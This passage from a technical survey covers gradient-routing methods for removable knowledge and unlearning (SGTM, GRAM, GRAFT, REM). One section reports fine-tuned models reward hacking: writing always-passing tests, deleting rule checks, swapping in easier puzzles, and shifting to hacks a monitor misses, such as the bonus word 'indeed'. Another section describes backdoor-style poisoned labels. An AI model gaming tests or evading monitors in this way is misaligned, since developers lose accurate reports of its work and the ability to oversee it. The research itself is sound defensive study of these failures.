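| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |
| Related sciences | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |

A negative penalty means the model did better than the ordinary model. The filtered models improve on general knowledge because their whole training budget goes to a narrower range of text. Shilov and colleagues also give SGTM's general penalty as 6% in places, but the discrepancy makes no practical difference.

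The methods differ more on biology than the percentages make it seem. The SGTM model matches an ordinary model trained with about 1% of the compute, and the weakly filtered model matches one trained with about 5%. The 1% figure is an extrapolation, because the smallest model used to fit the curve was trained with about 1.8% of the largest model's compute.

The penalty also depends on loss being a fair measure of capability. These models are too small to give meaningful results on the WMDP questions, so Shilov and colleagues couldn't check whether a 99% penalty on biology text means a comparable drop in the models' ability to answer questions about it.

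### Disturbed gradients

Shilov and colleagues attribute the 2024 form's poor performance to the distorted gradients that reach its lower layers. But that form also leaves some layers unmasked and lets forget examples update the output matrices.

Like the 2024 form, the version of SGTM with open output matrices lets forget examples update those matrices, but its gradients are otherwise undisturbed. It ends with a better retain loss than full SGTM, so open output matrices can't explain why the 2024 form does so badly on retain text. The disturbed gradients are the most likely cause, although no run in the comparison isolated their effect.

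Activation masking has a different problem, which is that it leaves only one attention head and 64 hidden units in each block to predict the text of a biology article. Parameter-gradient masking avoids both problems.

### Damage from ablation

The 2024 experiments show how much ablation can harm a network that hasn't been prepared for it. Cloud and colleagues trained a story model from scratch with 64 extra hidden units in each of its first five blocks. After deleting those units, they repaired the model on 64 retain stories, usually in one or two steps.

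Even after the repair, the model did worse on retain stories than an ordinary model, and the gap grew in proportion to the amount of data routed. Routing had made the rest of the network depend on the units that were later ablated. In a control model with the same extra units but no routing, ablation had a negligible effect, so ablation alone doesn't explain the gap.

Cloud and colleagues suspected that their negative mask weights trained the original units to make words like "tree" less likely, while the new units learned to make them more likely. Deleting the new units would then leave nothing to offset the original units' suppression of those words. A sample from a longer-trained version of the model seems to fit this explanation, with a word missing after "big": "they found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy". But the measurements suggest the opposite. The ablated models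 had a lower average loss on the routed words than a model that had never seen the forget stories, and a higher average loss on the other words in those stories.

The damage was much larger in the 700-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 hidden units in each of the first eight layers. The training text included about 13 billion tokens of educational web pages and half of the WMDP benchmark's biology forget set. Ablating the virology units raised the loss more on general web text (by 1.939) than on the held-out biology text (by 1.687).

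The 32-step repair used about 4.2 million tokens of web text, around 0.03% of the original training data. The general loss ended 0.032 above its starting point of 2.925, but it was measured after the model had also trained for up to 20 steps on two forget examples, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the repair. The increase is small but not trivial, since with the illustrative $\beta$ of 0.1 it would amount to a compute penalty of about 10%.

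By the same point, the loss on the biology text was only 0.182 above its starting value. Some of that recovery may have come from the general web text, which can also contain biology. A developer who repairs a model this way should measure the forget loss after the repair and before the model sees any forget examples.

Retain-side masking prevents much of the damage in advance, even though SGTM applies it to only a tenth of the non-biology text. Shilov and colleagues adjusted only the token biases after ablation, and the general penalty was still at most 5 or 6%.

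### How GRAM varies the masks

Roland and colleagues varied the amount of retain-side masking directly. Their method with removable modules, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small MLP for each specialised domain beside the main MLP in every block. If $E_1$ is the main MLP and $E_2, \dots, E_N$ are the modules, the combined output for an input $h$ is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h),$$

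where $m_1$ is always 1 and each other $m_i$ is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Specialised text runs through the main MLP and the matching module. The module always learns from it, while the general weights, which include attention and the embeddings, learn from it with probability $p_{\text{as}}$. General text always updates the general weights. With probability $p_{\text{cr}}$, a randomly chosen module is also switched on and trained. When $p_{\text{cr}}$ is 0, every batch of general text gets retain-side masking, and when it is 1, none does.

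Roland and colleagues report a compute ratio, the fraction of its training run that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. This ratio isn't interchangeable with the Wikipedia compute penalties, although a ratio of 0.95 resembles a penalty of 5%. The ratio comes from the learning curve of a single model size, whereas the penalties come from finished models of several sizes.

One experiment compared different settings on 26-million-parameter models trained from scratch on children's stories, with four topics as the specialised domains. With full retain-side masking, the model's ratio on general stories was 0.98 with all modules off but 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never learned not to interfere on general text. With no retain-side masking, the ratio with all modules off was 0.79. For $p_{\text{cr}}$ between 0.4 and 0.8, it was about 0.93 whether a module was on or not.

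The best amount of retain-side masking therefore depends on which model the developer plans to use. A developer who will release only the ablated model should apply the masking to all retain text. If the developer also wants the complete model, they have to accept a somewhat worse ablated model or train the modules on some general text in another way.

### Less training for the weights that stay

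Under SGTM, the retained parameters learn nothing from the labelled biology articles, while an ordinary model learns both English and biology from them. Missing 3.7% of training would produce a penalty of about 3.7%, which is most of the 5% penalty on general knowledge. The missed articles probably account for less than that, since a model learns less about history or film from a biology article than from the average article. The weak filter replaced the same 3.7% of the text and gained 10%, so differences of a few percentage points here are weak evidence.

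A looser mask restores some of that training to the retained parameters. In the story models, Roland and colleagues raised $p_{\text{as}}$, the chance that specialised text updates the general weights, from 0 to 1. The ratio rose from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories and from 0.88 to 1.04 on the specialised topic whose module stayed on. It also rose from 0.69 to 0.89 on the topics that ablation was meant to remove. Every increase in $p_{\text{as}}$ improved capability but weakened forgetting, and the researchers settled on values of 0.3 to 0.5.

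The number of modules had little effect on retained capability. Roland and colleagues trained another set of story models from scratch, keeping the specialised share of the training text at one fifth and dividing it among 4 to 20 topics. The ratio on general stories stayed at about 0.88 throughout. With more topics, forgetting became slightly less effective because each module had less text to learn from.

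Some of the loss of capability seen with routing may come from how the code groups its data. Filling each training step with a single kind of text keeps the gradients separate, but it also harms the model. Roland and colleagues tested this in 200-million-parameter models trained from scratch. An ordinary model trained this way had a ratio of 0.95 on general text and 0.76 on the specialised domains, relative to the same model trained with mixed steps. The specialised domains made up only about 1% of the text, so few steps were devoted to them.

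To mix the data safely within a step, the researchers divided each step into small batches and applied `detach()` to the weights of every module that should not learn from a given batch. With mixed steps, GRAM's ratio rose from 0.94 to 0.99 on general text and from 0.75 to 1.11 on the retained specialised domain, while the ratio on the forgotten domains went from 0.70 to 0.69. Each setting was run only once, but the gain on the retained domain is far larger than any gain from adjusting the masks.

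### Related knowledge lost with the target

SGTM's penalty of 38% on the related sciences is much larger than its penalty on general knowledge. Some loss is unavoidable because biology articles also cover medicine and chemistry. The weak filter, which removes only the biology articles, has a penalty of 7%.

SGTM trains on every medical and chemical article that the weak filter keeps, so missing articles don't explain the other 31 points. Most of those articles were unlabelled, and the model trained on them with the forget parameters on. When an article on an infection overlapped with biology, the forget parameters probably already helped to predict it and learned more from it, and ablating them then removed that knowledge.

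Shilov and colleagues count this partly as a success, since the model learned less biology from medical articles than the weakly filtered model did. How much of the missing knowledge was biology meant to be removed, rather than medicine worth keeping, can't be determined from the loss. Separate test questions on biology and medicine would be more informative, but would need a larger model.

The strict filter avoids the overlap by dropping the related articles, with a 67% penalty. As a compromise, a developer could label more of the related articles as retain data. The retained parameters would then have to predict those articles on their own and should keep more medical knowledge, but they would also learn whatever biology the articles contain.

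The GRAM experiments are less informative about this problem because their general test data pools web pages, code and academic papers. A loss confined to the areas of medicine closest to virology could be too small to notice in the average. Roland and colleagues warn that no method may be able to separate capabilities that overlap heavily.

### Keeping a useful model before ablation

The complete model that full SGTM produces is a poor choice for trusted users who need biology. Even before ablation, its biology penalty is 85%, so it performs only as well on biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. Labelled biology articles can update only 1.7% of the weights, too few to learn the subject well in the training time available.

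Shilov and colleagues got a much better full model by relaxing the mask so that biology articles also updated the MLP's down-projections and the embedding table. Before ablation, the biology penalty fell to 30%, the penalty on related sciences was 3%, and the model was 1% better than the ordinary model on general knowledge. After ablation, the biology penalty was 88%, compared with 99% under full masking and 95% for the weak filter.

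At 88%, the restricted model knows as much biology as an ordinary model trained with 12% of the compute, more than twice the 5% that remains after weak filtering. Whether a developer could accept this depends on how dangerous the remaining knowledge is. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the looser mask, because the relaxed version had 256 forget units per block instead of the default 64 and labelled a larger share of general articles as retain data.

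GRAM also aims to produce a capable full model, and it uses similar means. In the 800-million-parameter model, each module has 49 million parameters and is a tenth as wide as the main MLP. Specialised text appears at three or four times its natural share, and half of the specialised batches also update the general weights. Switching on all four modules at once left performance in each domain intact, although the model had never trained in that configuration.

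### GRAM against separately trained models

The natural alternative to GRAM is to train a separate filtered model for each combination of capabilities a developer wants to offer. Roland and colleagues compared the two approaches on five combinations: general knowledge alone, and general knowledge plus each of four specialised domains. They also tested a branched method, which pretrains one model without specialised text, freezes it, and trains a LoRA adapter for each domain. The table gives compute ratios for the 26-million-parameter story models, averaged over three runs.

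| Method | General stories | Retained topic | Forgotten topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Frozen model with adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |

Filtering a topic out of the training data still leaves a ratio of about 0.78 on that topic, because all the stories use much the same simple language. GRAM's ratio of 0.77 is therefore about as much forgetting as filtering achieves. The frozen model does worse on general stories because part of the fixed training budget goes to the adapters.

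The gap closed in a more realistic setting, with 800-million-parameter models trained from scratch on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and general papers, plus 40 million tokens for each of the four specialised domains. GRAM and the adapters both came close to the filtered models on general, retained and forgotten text. GRAM produced all five combinations from one training run, using the compute of an ordinary run, whereas filtering needed five runs. Adapters couldn't be combined as freely as GRAM's modules, and performance generally fell when more than one adapter was active.

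Roland and colleagues then trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the general text from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's on both retained and forgotten text. With both methods, larger models fell further behind an ordinary model on the forgotten domains. The researchers suspect that a small model improves on virology text mostly by learning ordinary English, which it can also learn from other text, while a large model's improvement depends more on learning virology itself.

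At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology, the retained domain, but this result needs some caution. The researchers had switched to mixed training steps at that size without reducing the extra virology text they had used to compensate for the old method, and they expect a properly tuned run would only match filtering. They also trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters.

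All of these comparisons assume correct labels, which favours filtering.

### What carries over to fine-tuning

If a developer fine-tunes by freezing the whole pretrained model and training a single forget adapter, the mask can't disturb the training of any retained parameter, and the model needs no repair after ablation. The adapters that Roland and colleagues trained on frozen models are direct evidence that this can work about as well as filtering. However, those frozen models had never seen the specialised domains, which an ordinary pretrained model usually has.

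Ablation damage can return when the developer wants to keep part of the fine-tuning. In a system like GRAFT, if both adapters are active on retain examples, the retained adapter can come to depend on the removed one, as the retained units did in the 2024 models. Retain-side masking should help for the same reason as in pretraining. Briefly training on retain data could also repair the damage, but it may teach the model some of the forget material again.

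Discarding the forget adapter can still remove related knowledge. If a company fine-tunes on customer letters and routes complaints to the forget adapter, that adapter may also learn the company's product names and house style. Discarding it removes those too, unless the other adapter also learns them from retain examples. Anything the base model had already learned about the products remains.

The choice between a small MLP and a LoRA adapter probably matters little. Roland and colleagues built GRAM with each, using equal numbers of parameters, in 100-million-parameter models trained from scratch, and got similar results. The two also performed similarly when trained on a frozen model. The training procedure made more difference than the form of the module.

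The penalties measured in pretraining don't carry over to fine-tuning. A 5% penalty on general knowledge means 5% of the compute for a whole pretraining run, which is often far more than all of fine-tuning uses. A more useful baseline for a fine-tuned model is the same pretrained model fine-tuned only on the retain examples, with the same number of steps and the same retained adapter.

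## Fine-tuning on new material so that it can be removed

A developer who knows before fine-tuning that some of the new material may need to be removed later can keep it out of the weights that will be kept. For example, a company adapting an open model to its customer correspondence would proceed in six steps.

1. Freeze the pretrained weights and attach two adapters, one to keep (the retained adapter) and one to delete (the forget adapter). Both start with an output of zero, so the model's behaviour doesn't change yet.
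2. Mark the letters whose content the model may have to lose.
3. Train on the marked letters, but let them update only the forget adapter.
4. Train the retained adapter on the other letters, with the forget adapter switched off for at least some of them.
5. Delete the forget adapter.
6. Test the remaining model on questions about the marked letters and on its ordinary work.

In the last step, the loss on the marked letters should be only as high as it would be for a model never trained on them, because such a model would still make reasonable guesses. *H2DF* (2026) illustrates this with an invented case in which a memorised answer has a loss of 0.4, while comparable answers that weren't in the training data have losses between 1.4 and 2.2. After a successful removal, the memorised answer's loss should rise into that range. If it is still 0.4, either the pretrained model could already produce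 the answer or the retained adapter learned it from an unmarked letter.

### How GRAFT routes its updates

GRAFT, the system that Ward and colleagues built against reward hacking, follows this procedure. Both of its adapters are small MLPs that run beside the frozen MLP in every block. For an input vector $x$, the block computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x), \qquad g(x) = W_{\text{down}}\bigl(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\bigr),$$

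where $g_R$ is the retained adapter, $g_F$ is the forget adapter and SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function. The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ starts at zero. In an 8-billion-parameter model, each adapter has 64 hidden units per block, and the two together add about 0.7% to the model's weights.

The main version of GRAFT uses reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each prompt, a program gives each attempt a reward, and the update makes higher-reward attempts more likely and lower-reward ones less likely. A monitor flags the attempts it identifies as hacks.

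| Example | Forward pass | Retained adapter | Forget adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged attempt | Both adapters on | Not updated | Updated at double strength |
| Unflagged attempt | Both adapters on | Updated | Updated |
| Anchor example | Only the retained adapter on | Updated | Not updated |

Anchor examples apply retain-side masking, and they usually come from a separate task that offers no way to cheat.

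Reinforcement learning scores each attempt relative to the others in its group, so masking alone would distort the retained adapter's training. If a group contains two flagged hacks with a reward of 1, an honest solution with a reward of 1 and a failure with a reward of 0, the average reward is 0.75. The honest solution then scores +0.25 and the failure −0.75. These two attempts train the retained adapter, and Ward and colleagues found that their negative total was bad for its stability. They therefore average only the unflagged rewards, which gives an average of 0.5 and scores of +0.5 and −0.5. They also divide the scores by the spread of rewards in the whole group, which leaves the total at zero.

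The double-strength update makes up for the masked adapter. Only one of the two equally large adapters learns from a flagged attempt, so without the doubling, the complete model would learn flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones. The monitor would then act like a mild penalty on the hacks it detects. Adam would partly cancel the doubling because it divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so GRAFT estimates that size from the gradients as they would be without routing.

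Ward and colleagues also tried LoRA adapters, which separated the behaviour less well. Two LoRA adapters on the same matrix add up to a single change, $W + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2$. If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ were unrestricted matrices, every unflagged example would give them the same gradient,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_2},$$

and they would learn much the same things. Low rank weakens the effect but probably doesn't eliminate it. Two MLP adapters have hidden units of their own, so their gradients differ.

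The developer ablates the forget adapter by setting its $W_{\text{down}}$ to zero. The developer can then merge the retained adapter with the frozen MLP into one slightly wider MLP, which ordinary software can run.

### Reward hacking at 8 billion and 135 million parameters

The largest reinforcement learning experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a number puzzle. The model has to combine a set of numbers, such as 44, 19 and 35, to reach a target, such as 98, using each number once. It returns its solution and a test for it in separate files, and earns the full reward if the solution passes the test. It can cheat by writing a test that always passes, by removing the rule that each number appears once, or by swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor caught every always-passing test and nothing else. Before the experiment, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned the model on data that included hacks, so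 it already cheated in 4.7% of attempts at the start.

With no intervention, the model learned to substitute an always-passing test in most attempts. With a penalty for flagged attempts, it stopped doing this but removed the rule check in about 26% of attempts. A developer relying only on the monitor might have concluded that this model didn't hack. Under GRAFT, the complete model used always-passing tests in up to 38% of attempts, and ablation reduced hacks of all kinds to 1.6%. On a version of the puzzle that can't be hacked, the ablated model solved about 16 percentage points more than the starting model, as good as the best alternatives. A control with the same two adapters but no routing did equally well on the puzzle but hacked in roughly 22% of attempts after ablation, so deleting half of the new weights doesn't explain GRAFT's lower hacking rate.

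The experiment doesn't show whether ablation would have removed hacks that the monitor couldn't see, because GRAFT prevented them from becoming common during training. The complete model was already earning its reward with the always-passing test, so other hacks would have added little. GRAFT's lead also depended on how often the model could cheat. When only half of the prompts could be hacked, GRAFT did only as well as inoculation prompting, in which the model is instructed to misbehave during training but not afterwards.

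Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M on six toy tasks, and in some of these the complete model kept producing undetectable hacks throughout training. In one task, the model answers questions such as what colour a banana is, and earns a bonus for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor misses "indeed", and when the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model learned to use that word consistently. Across the six tasks, penalties and filtering both suppressed the hacks that the monitor could detect but left high rates of those it couldn't. GRAFT had the lowest hack rates after ablation. It also performed the tasks better than the starting model, though often worse than the model trained with the reward penalty. Its anchor examples came from the same tasks, with a penalty on flagged answers, so the retained adapter did learn a little from the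 monitor's flags.

The anchor examples made little difference in the number puzzle, where task performance was 79.2% with them and 77.8% without. But in the toy tasks, leaving them out reduced performance almost to zero in two cases and below the starting model's in a third. These drops reflect a dependence on the deleted weights, which retain-side masking is meant to prevent.

GRAFT can fail in two other ways. If the complete model starts to hack on every attempt, it produces no honest solutions for the retained adapter to learn from. This happened in a version of a sorting task where the model couldn't tell the hackable prompts from the others. The forget adapter may also learn something too specific to cover the hacks the monitor misses. In an addition task, the monitor originally caught "indeed" and missed the other three bonus words. When Ward and colleagues swapped which words it caught,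 the ablated model still hacked about 60% of the time.

### Imitating a stronger model without its hacks

In a larger test of distillation, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on transcripts of stronger models doing coding tasks on a command line. Half of the transcripts contained reward hacking, and the researchers marked a random fifth of those, or 10% of the data. About 44% of the unmarked transcripts were therefore still hacks, and nearly all the unmarked transcripts updated both adapters. A random 1% of the unmarked transcripts, hacks included, served as anchor examples. Unmarked hacks are less of a problem with a fixed data set than in reinforcement learning, where the model can go on to produce more of the hacks it has learned.

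On 99 held-out tasks, with a prompt that told the model to cheat, the results were as follows.

| Model | Tasks hacked when told to cheat |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | About 30% |
| Fine-tuned with all hacks filtered out | About 30% |
| Two adapters, no routing, one deleted | About 80% |
| GRAFT after ablation | 0% |

GRAFT matched the perfectly filtered model in correct solutions. Without the prompt, most methods hacked in fewer than about 5% of tasks. These included the control without routing, which also solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT. Hack rates were higher only for the model trained on everything and the model trained with just the marked hacks filtered out. Each method was trained only once.

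The usual ideal in unlearning is a model that never saw the forget set, as with perfect filtering. That model cheated about 30% of the time when told to, whereas the ablated model never did, so the ablated model must have learned something else. The forget adapter may have pushed the model to hack more than the transcripts called for, so that the retained adapter learned to counteract it and continued to suppress hacking after the forget adapter was ablated. Ward and colleagues point out that a model that ignores an instruction to cheat may not be desirable, because the user asked it to cheat.

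### From behaviour to facts

GRAFT removes a learned behaviour rather than stored facts. Its experiments measure how often a model cheats, and they provide no evidence that the ablated model has forgotten how to cheat. Before the forget adapter existed, Qwen3-8B could already write a test that always passes, so that ability is in the frozen weights.

The mask works for facts as it does in training from scratch. If a fact is new to the pretrained model and appears only in marked examples, the update that teaches it goes into the forget adapter, and removing the adapter removes that update. This follows from how the update works, so it doesn't depend on evidence from reward hacking.

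The results on hacks that the monitor missed are harder to apply to facts. Different hacks have something in common, and a forget adapter can learn it. After training on the number puzzle, the complete Qwen3-8B also hard-coded answers in a different set of programming exercises, a hack it had not used in training. Its hack rate there was 39.6%, against 11.5% for the starting model and 9.9% after ablation. Separate facts have much less in common. Learning that the father was a florist does not help a model predict the mother's trade. The adapters have little left to learn from an unmarked letter that repeats a marked fact, but both will learn a new fact from an unmarked letter. Correct labels therefore probably matter more for facts in fine-tuning than they did for hacks.

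### A separate adapter, trained on its own

The simplest alternative is to train a LoRA adapter on the forget examples alone and later drop it, with no routing. If the labels are complete and the data are fixed in advance, the developer can train the retained adapter only on the retain examples, without ever attaching the forget adapter. Dropping the forget adapter then leaves exactly the model that fine-tuning on filtered data would produce. Routing can't remove more than this, but it can produce a complete model whose two adapters have learned to work together, at the risk that the retained adapter comes to rely on the forget adapter.

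Africa and Holmes (2026) observed that risk in an independent test of GRAFT, reported in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters on a mix of reckless and safe advice about extreme sports. Both kinds of answer included historical background, which the models were still supposed to learn. They marked every reckless answer. They also ran a method that trains one adapter on the unwanted trait, then keeps it attached and frozen while a second adapter learns the task.

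| Method | Danger score (Qwen, Gemma, OLMo) | Answers with history (Qwen, Gemma, OLMo) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.89, 0.77, 0.43 | 89.7%, 94.5%, 49.5% |
| Frozen separate adapter | 0.32, 0.22, 0.32 | 2.5%, 6.0%, 1.3% |
| GRAFT | 0.08, 0.08, 0.11 | 89.2%, 12.7%, 75.7% |

GRAFT removed more of the dangerous advice than any other method in the comparison. Even prompts found by automated search drew believable dangerous advice from its models at most 2.5% of the time. But on Gemma, GRAFT also removed most of the history. The marked answers contained history too, so the forget adapter learned it, and deleting the adapter removed it. Results on financial advice followed the same pattern. GRAFT broke down in 3 of the 23 combinations of task and model: training diverged, the forget adapter failed to hold the unwanted trait, or the ablated model wrote nonsense.

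Africa and Holmes used GRAFT's published settings, adjusting only the learning rate. Those settings apply retain-side masking to just 1% of the unmarked examples. When every label is correct, a developer could apply the masking to all of them. The retained adapter would then train alone on the safe answers, which amounts to filtering. The sports comparison didn't include a model trained this way, so it doesn't show how much of the lost history was avoidable.

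When some forget examples are unlabeled, training the retained adapter on its own is no longer safe, because it would learn from those examples directly. To address this, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, train a separate LoRA on examples of the unwanted trait from another source, freeze it, and attach it while a new adapter learns from data that contain both wanted and unwanted traits. The frozen adapter already predicts the unwanted part, so training puts less pressure on the new adapter to learn it. In nine fine-tuning setups, the basic version strongly suppressed unwanted traits but kept less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting did, though the uncertainty was too large to rank the methods firmly.

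One of the nine setups comes closer to testing knowledge than any of the GRAFT experiments. The training answers were in French, written in a cipher that the pretrained model couldn't use. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without learning the cipher. Ordinary fine-tuning began to teach it the cipher, and its quality score rose from near 0 after 5,000 examples to above 0.20 after 50,000. With the frozen adapter attached during training, the model learned to answer in French but didn't reliably acquire the cipher. An adapter that is later removed can thus keep a new capability out of the remaining weights, even though every training example demonstrates it.

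Routing lets GRAFT's forget adapter keep learning from unmarked examples, so it may pick up part of what they teach, while a frozen adapter contains only what the marked examples taught it. Ward and colleagues compared the two approaches in the Qwen3-32B experiment, with four fifths of the hacks unmarked, and GRAFT did better. That was a single training run on a behaviour, so it doesn't establish whether GRAFT would also do better on facts.

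Reinforcement learning gives another reason to route gradients. The model produces its attempts during training, so nobody can sort them into two data sets beforehand. Discarding the flagged attempts still lets undetected hacks earn rewards, as the toy tasks showed.

### When nobody knows yet what to forget

All of these methods need at least some of the forget examples to be marked before or during training. Customers who ask a company to delete their data usually ask after training, and the company can't predict which customers will ask.

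One response is to divide the data into shards, train an adapter on each, and, after a deletion request, retrain only the adapter whose shard contained the customer's data. This gives exact unlearning, but *SAFE Machine Unlearning With Shard Graphs* (Dukler, 2023) describes how accuracy falls in image models as the number of shards grows, because each adapter sees less data. *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* also provides exact deletion of fine-tuning data by merging models, and groups related tasks so that each group has its own model.

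*Learn to be Unlearned* (2026), from the German information security research centre CISPA, describes a looser form of separation called clustered gradient routing. An algorithm first groups the training examples into clusters by meaning, without labels. The developer splits the model's parameters into non-overlapping blocks, and a small router learns which block should receive the main update from each cluster. The forward pass uses all the parameters, so every block contributes to every prediction. In the backward pass, a mask on each block's gradients directs most of the learning to the chosen block.

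Suppose a customer's complaints about a faulty heater fall into a cluster of warranty letters. When the customer asks for them to be deleted, the developer freezes the router, finds the block assigned to that cluster and applies an ordinary unlearning method to that block alone. The developer doesn't delete the block because that would also remove what the model learned from everyone else's warranty letters.

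CISPA's researchers tested the method on TOFU and MUSE, two benchmarks in which a model learns the forget material during fine-tuning. TOFU consists of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors, whom a pretrained model can't already know about. *Learning Samples Importance* (2026) uses a version in which the model has to forget 20 authors, with 400 questions between them. The three standard forget sets cover 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors, and *Cascade* (2026) runs all of them with the original model and a retrained one as references. Scoring covers four groups of questions, which are about the authors to forget, the other fictitious authors, real authors and general facts about the world. For each group, *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports how closely the model's answer overlaps with the right one and how much probability the model gives the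 right answer. Unlearning should lower the scores only for the first group.

MUSE uses longer texts, from news articles and the Harry Potter books. It tests whether the model can still continue a forgotten passage word for word and whether it can answer questions about the content. It also measures performance on retained text and privacy risk, meaning how well an attacker can tell that a text was in the training data. The standard is again a model retrained without the forget set, so *Divergence Decoding* (2026) treats results closer to that model's as better.

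*Learn to be Unlearned* reports that, on both benchmarks, clustered routing left the model more useful after unlearning than existing methods did, with comparable forgetting and privacy risk. Loss of utility is a real problem on TOFU. With Llama-3.1-8B, *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) measured 78% utility after a preference-training method had removed 1% of TOFU's authors, but only 2% after it had removed 5%. At 10%, the best method in that comparison was the paper's own, which kept utility at 72%.

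Clustered routing is based on the premise that unlearning does less damage when different knowledge is stored in different weights. Models trained from scratch provide some evidence for this. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) used SGTM to train six 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia, separating biology from other knowledge to a different degree in each. Unlearning caused more collateral damage when biology was less separated. The researchers caution that SGTM may also have changed other properties of the models.

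The company may find it hard to remove one customer's data because the clusters are organized by topic, not by customer. One person's letters about a heater, a late delivery and a refund may train three different blocks, and "main update" suggests that other blocks can learn a little from each letter too. Unlearning in one block would miss what the others learned. Within the block, removal relies on an ordinary unlearning method and shares its weaknesses, including any tendency of the forgotten material to return after a little further training. The blocks also have to exist before fine-tuning begins, so the method can't help with a model that someone else has already trained.

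## Moving knowledge a pretrained model already has

Training new forget parameters and then deleting them leaves a pretrained model's old knowledge in place. To move that knowledge, a method has to store it in the new parameters and remove it from the old ones.

Alex Cloud, first author of the 2024 paper on gradient routing, doubted that the method could move knowledge a pretrained model already has. In the online discussion of the paper, Cloud wrote that once a model has "settled on" ways of representing concepts, it seems too late to separate them, though this might be "a lack of imagination". Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, a co-author, had led several attempts to make Expand, Route, Ablate work as a fine-tuning method for unlearning, and all failed.

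In comments on the forum LessWrong (*All of cloud's Comments + Replies*), Cloud replaced "fine-tuning" with "post hoc", meaning any intervention after training. Cloud suspected that post hoc methods can't both robustly remove a capability that training strongly reinforced and keep good general performance, but agreed that there wasn't enough evidence yet. Cloud also pointed out that the smallest change that makes a model do badly at a task may be quite different from the smallest change that stops it from relearning the task.

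Some later evidence from models trained from scratch fits this suspicion. Roland and colleagues, including Cloud, found that GRAM resisted the recovery of removed capabilities under fine-tuning better than post hoc unlearning did. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* tested three unlearning algorithms and found that all three did less damage when there was more separation during pretraining. Ordinary pretrained models have not been prepared in either of these ways.

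Finding the relevant weights first would help, but it is hard to tell whether a search has found the right ones. *LACUNA* (2026) explains that nobody has independent information about where a pretrained model stores a fact, so checking one search method against another only shows whether they agree. It also cites experiments in which targeting the weights such a search picked out didn't explain whether unlearning or editing succeeded. Its own test models avoid the problem because the researchers fix the storage location before training the model on the data. The two methods below create a new location after training and try to move the knowledge there.

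### Redirecting bad labels in image classifiers

*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) studies image classifiers trained on data with some wrong labels. In one test, an attacker adds a small pattern to some training images and gives them all the same label, so the classifier learns to output that label whenever the pattern appears. The developer discovers the problem after training but finds only some of the bad images. Retraining without those isn't enough, because the others are still in the data.

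REM has four steps:

1. Add units with random weights to the layers of the trained network.
2. Train the old units to stop giving the wrong labels, using only the bad images found so far. Stop when they reproduce fewer than 20% of those labels.
3. Train the whole network on all the data, to repair the damage from step 2 and direct the wrong labels into the new units.
4. Delete the new units.

Steps 2 and 3 can repeat for up to ten passes over the data. Step 2 partly addresses Cloud's objection. If the old units still gave the wrong labels, nothing in training would cause other units to learn the same association, so Schoepf and colleagues remove it from the old units before trying to redirect it.

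The redirection in step 3 uses activation masking. Each image passes through all the old units and a fifth of the new ones, while the other new units output zero. Most images get a random fifth, but all the known bad images get the same fifth, so those units learn the wrong labels especially well. A bad image that nobody has found gets a random fifth, and on average a fifth of its new units are ones that the known bad images use.

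REM doesn't mask gradients. During the repair, a wrong label can therefore still train the old units, and REM relies on a second term in the loss to prevent this. With the settings used in the experiments, step 3 minimises

$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\ell_{\text{full}}}{\ell_{\text{full}}^{0}}\right)-2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{found}}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\ell_{\text{old}}}{\ell_{\text{old}}^{0}}\right).$$

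Here $\ell_{\text{full}}$ is the loss with the old and new units together, $\ell_{\text{old}}$ is the loss with the old units alone, and the superscript 0 marks the same losses in a reference copy with the initial weights. The first term trains the full network on all the labels, right and wrong. The second term, adapted from negative preference optimisation (NPO), raises the old units' loss on the known bad images. NPO is gentler than raising the forget loss directly, since once the loss is nine times its reference value, a further increase counts only a fifth as much as it did at the start. The paper prints the expression with the opposite sign, as a quantity to maximise.

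Schoepf and colleagues tested REM on a small convolutional network, ResNet-9, with 1,000 bad labels. They averaged the results over three kinds of corruption and over discovery rates from 10% to 100%.

| Method | Correct on the bad images | Correct on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Retraining without the known bad images | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| NPO alone | 64.8% | 87.6% |
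| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

In the attack with the added pattern, half of the bad images were known. Before unlearning, the old units alone gave the attacker's label to 99% of the bad images. After unlearning, they gave it to about 10%, but the network with its new units attached still gave the attacker's label.

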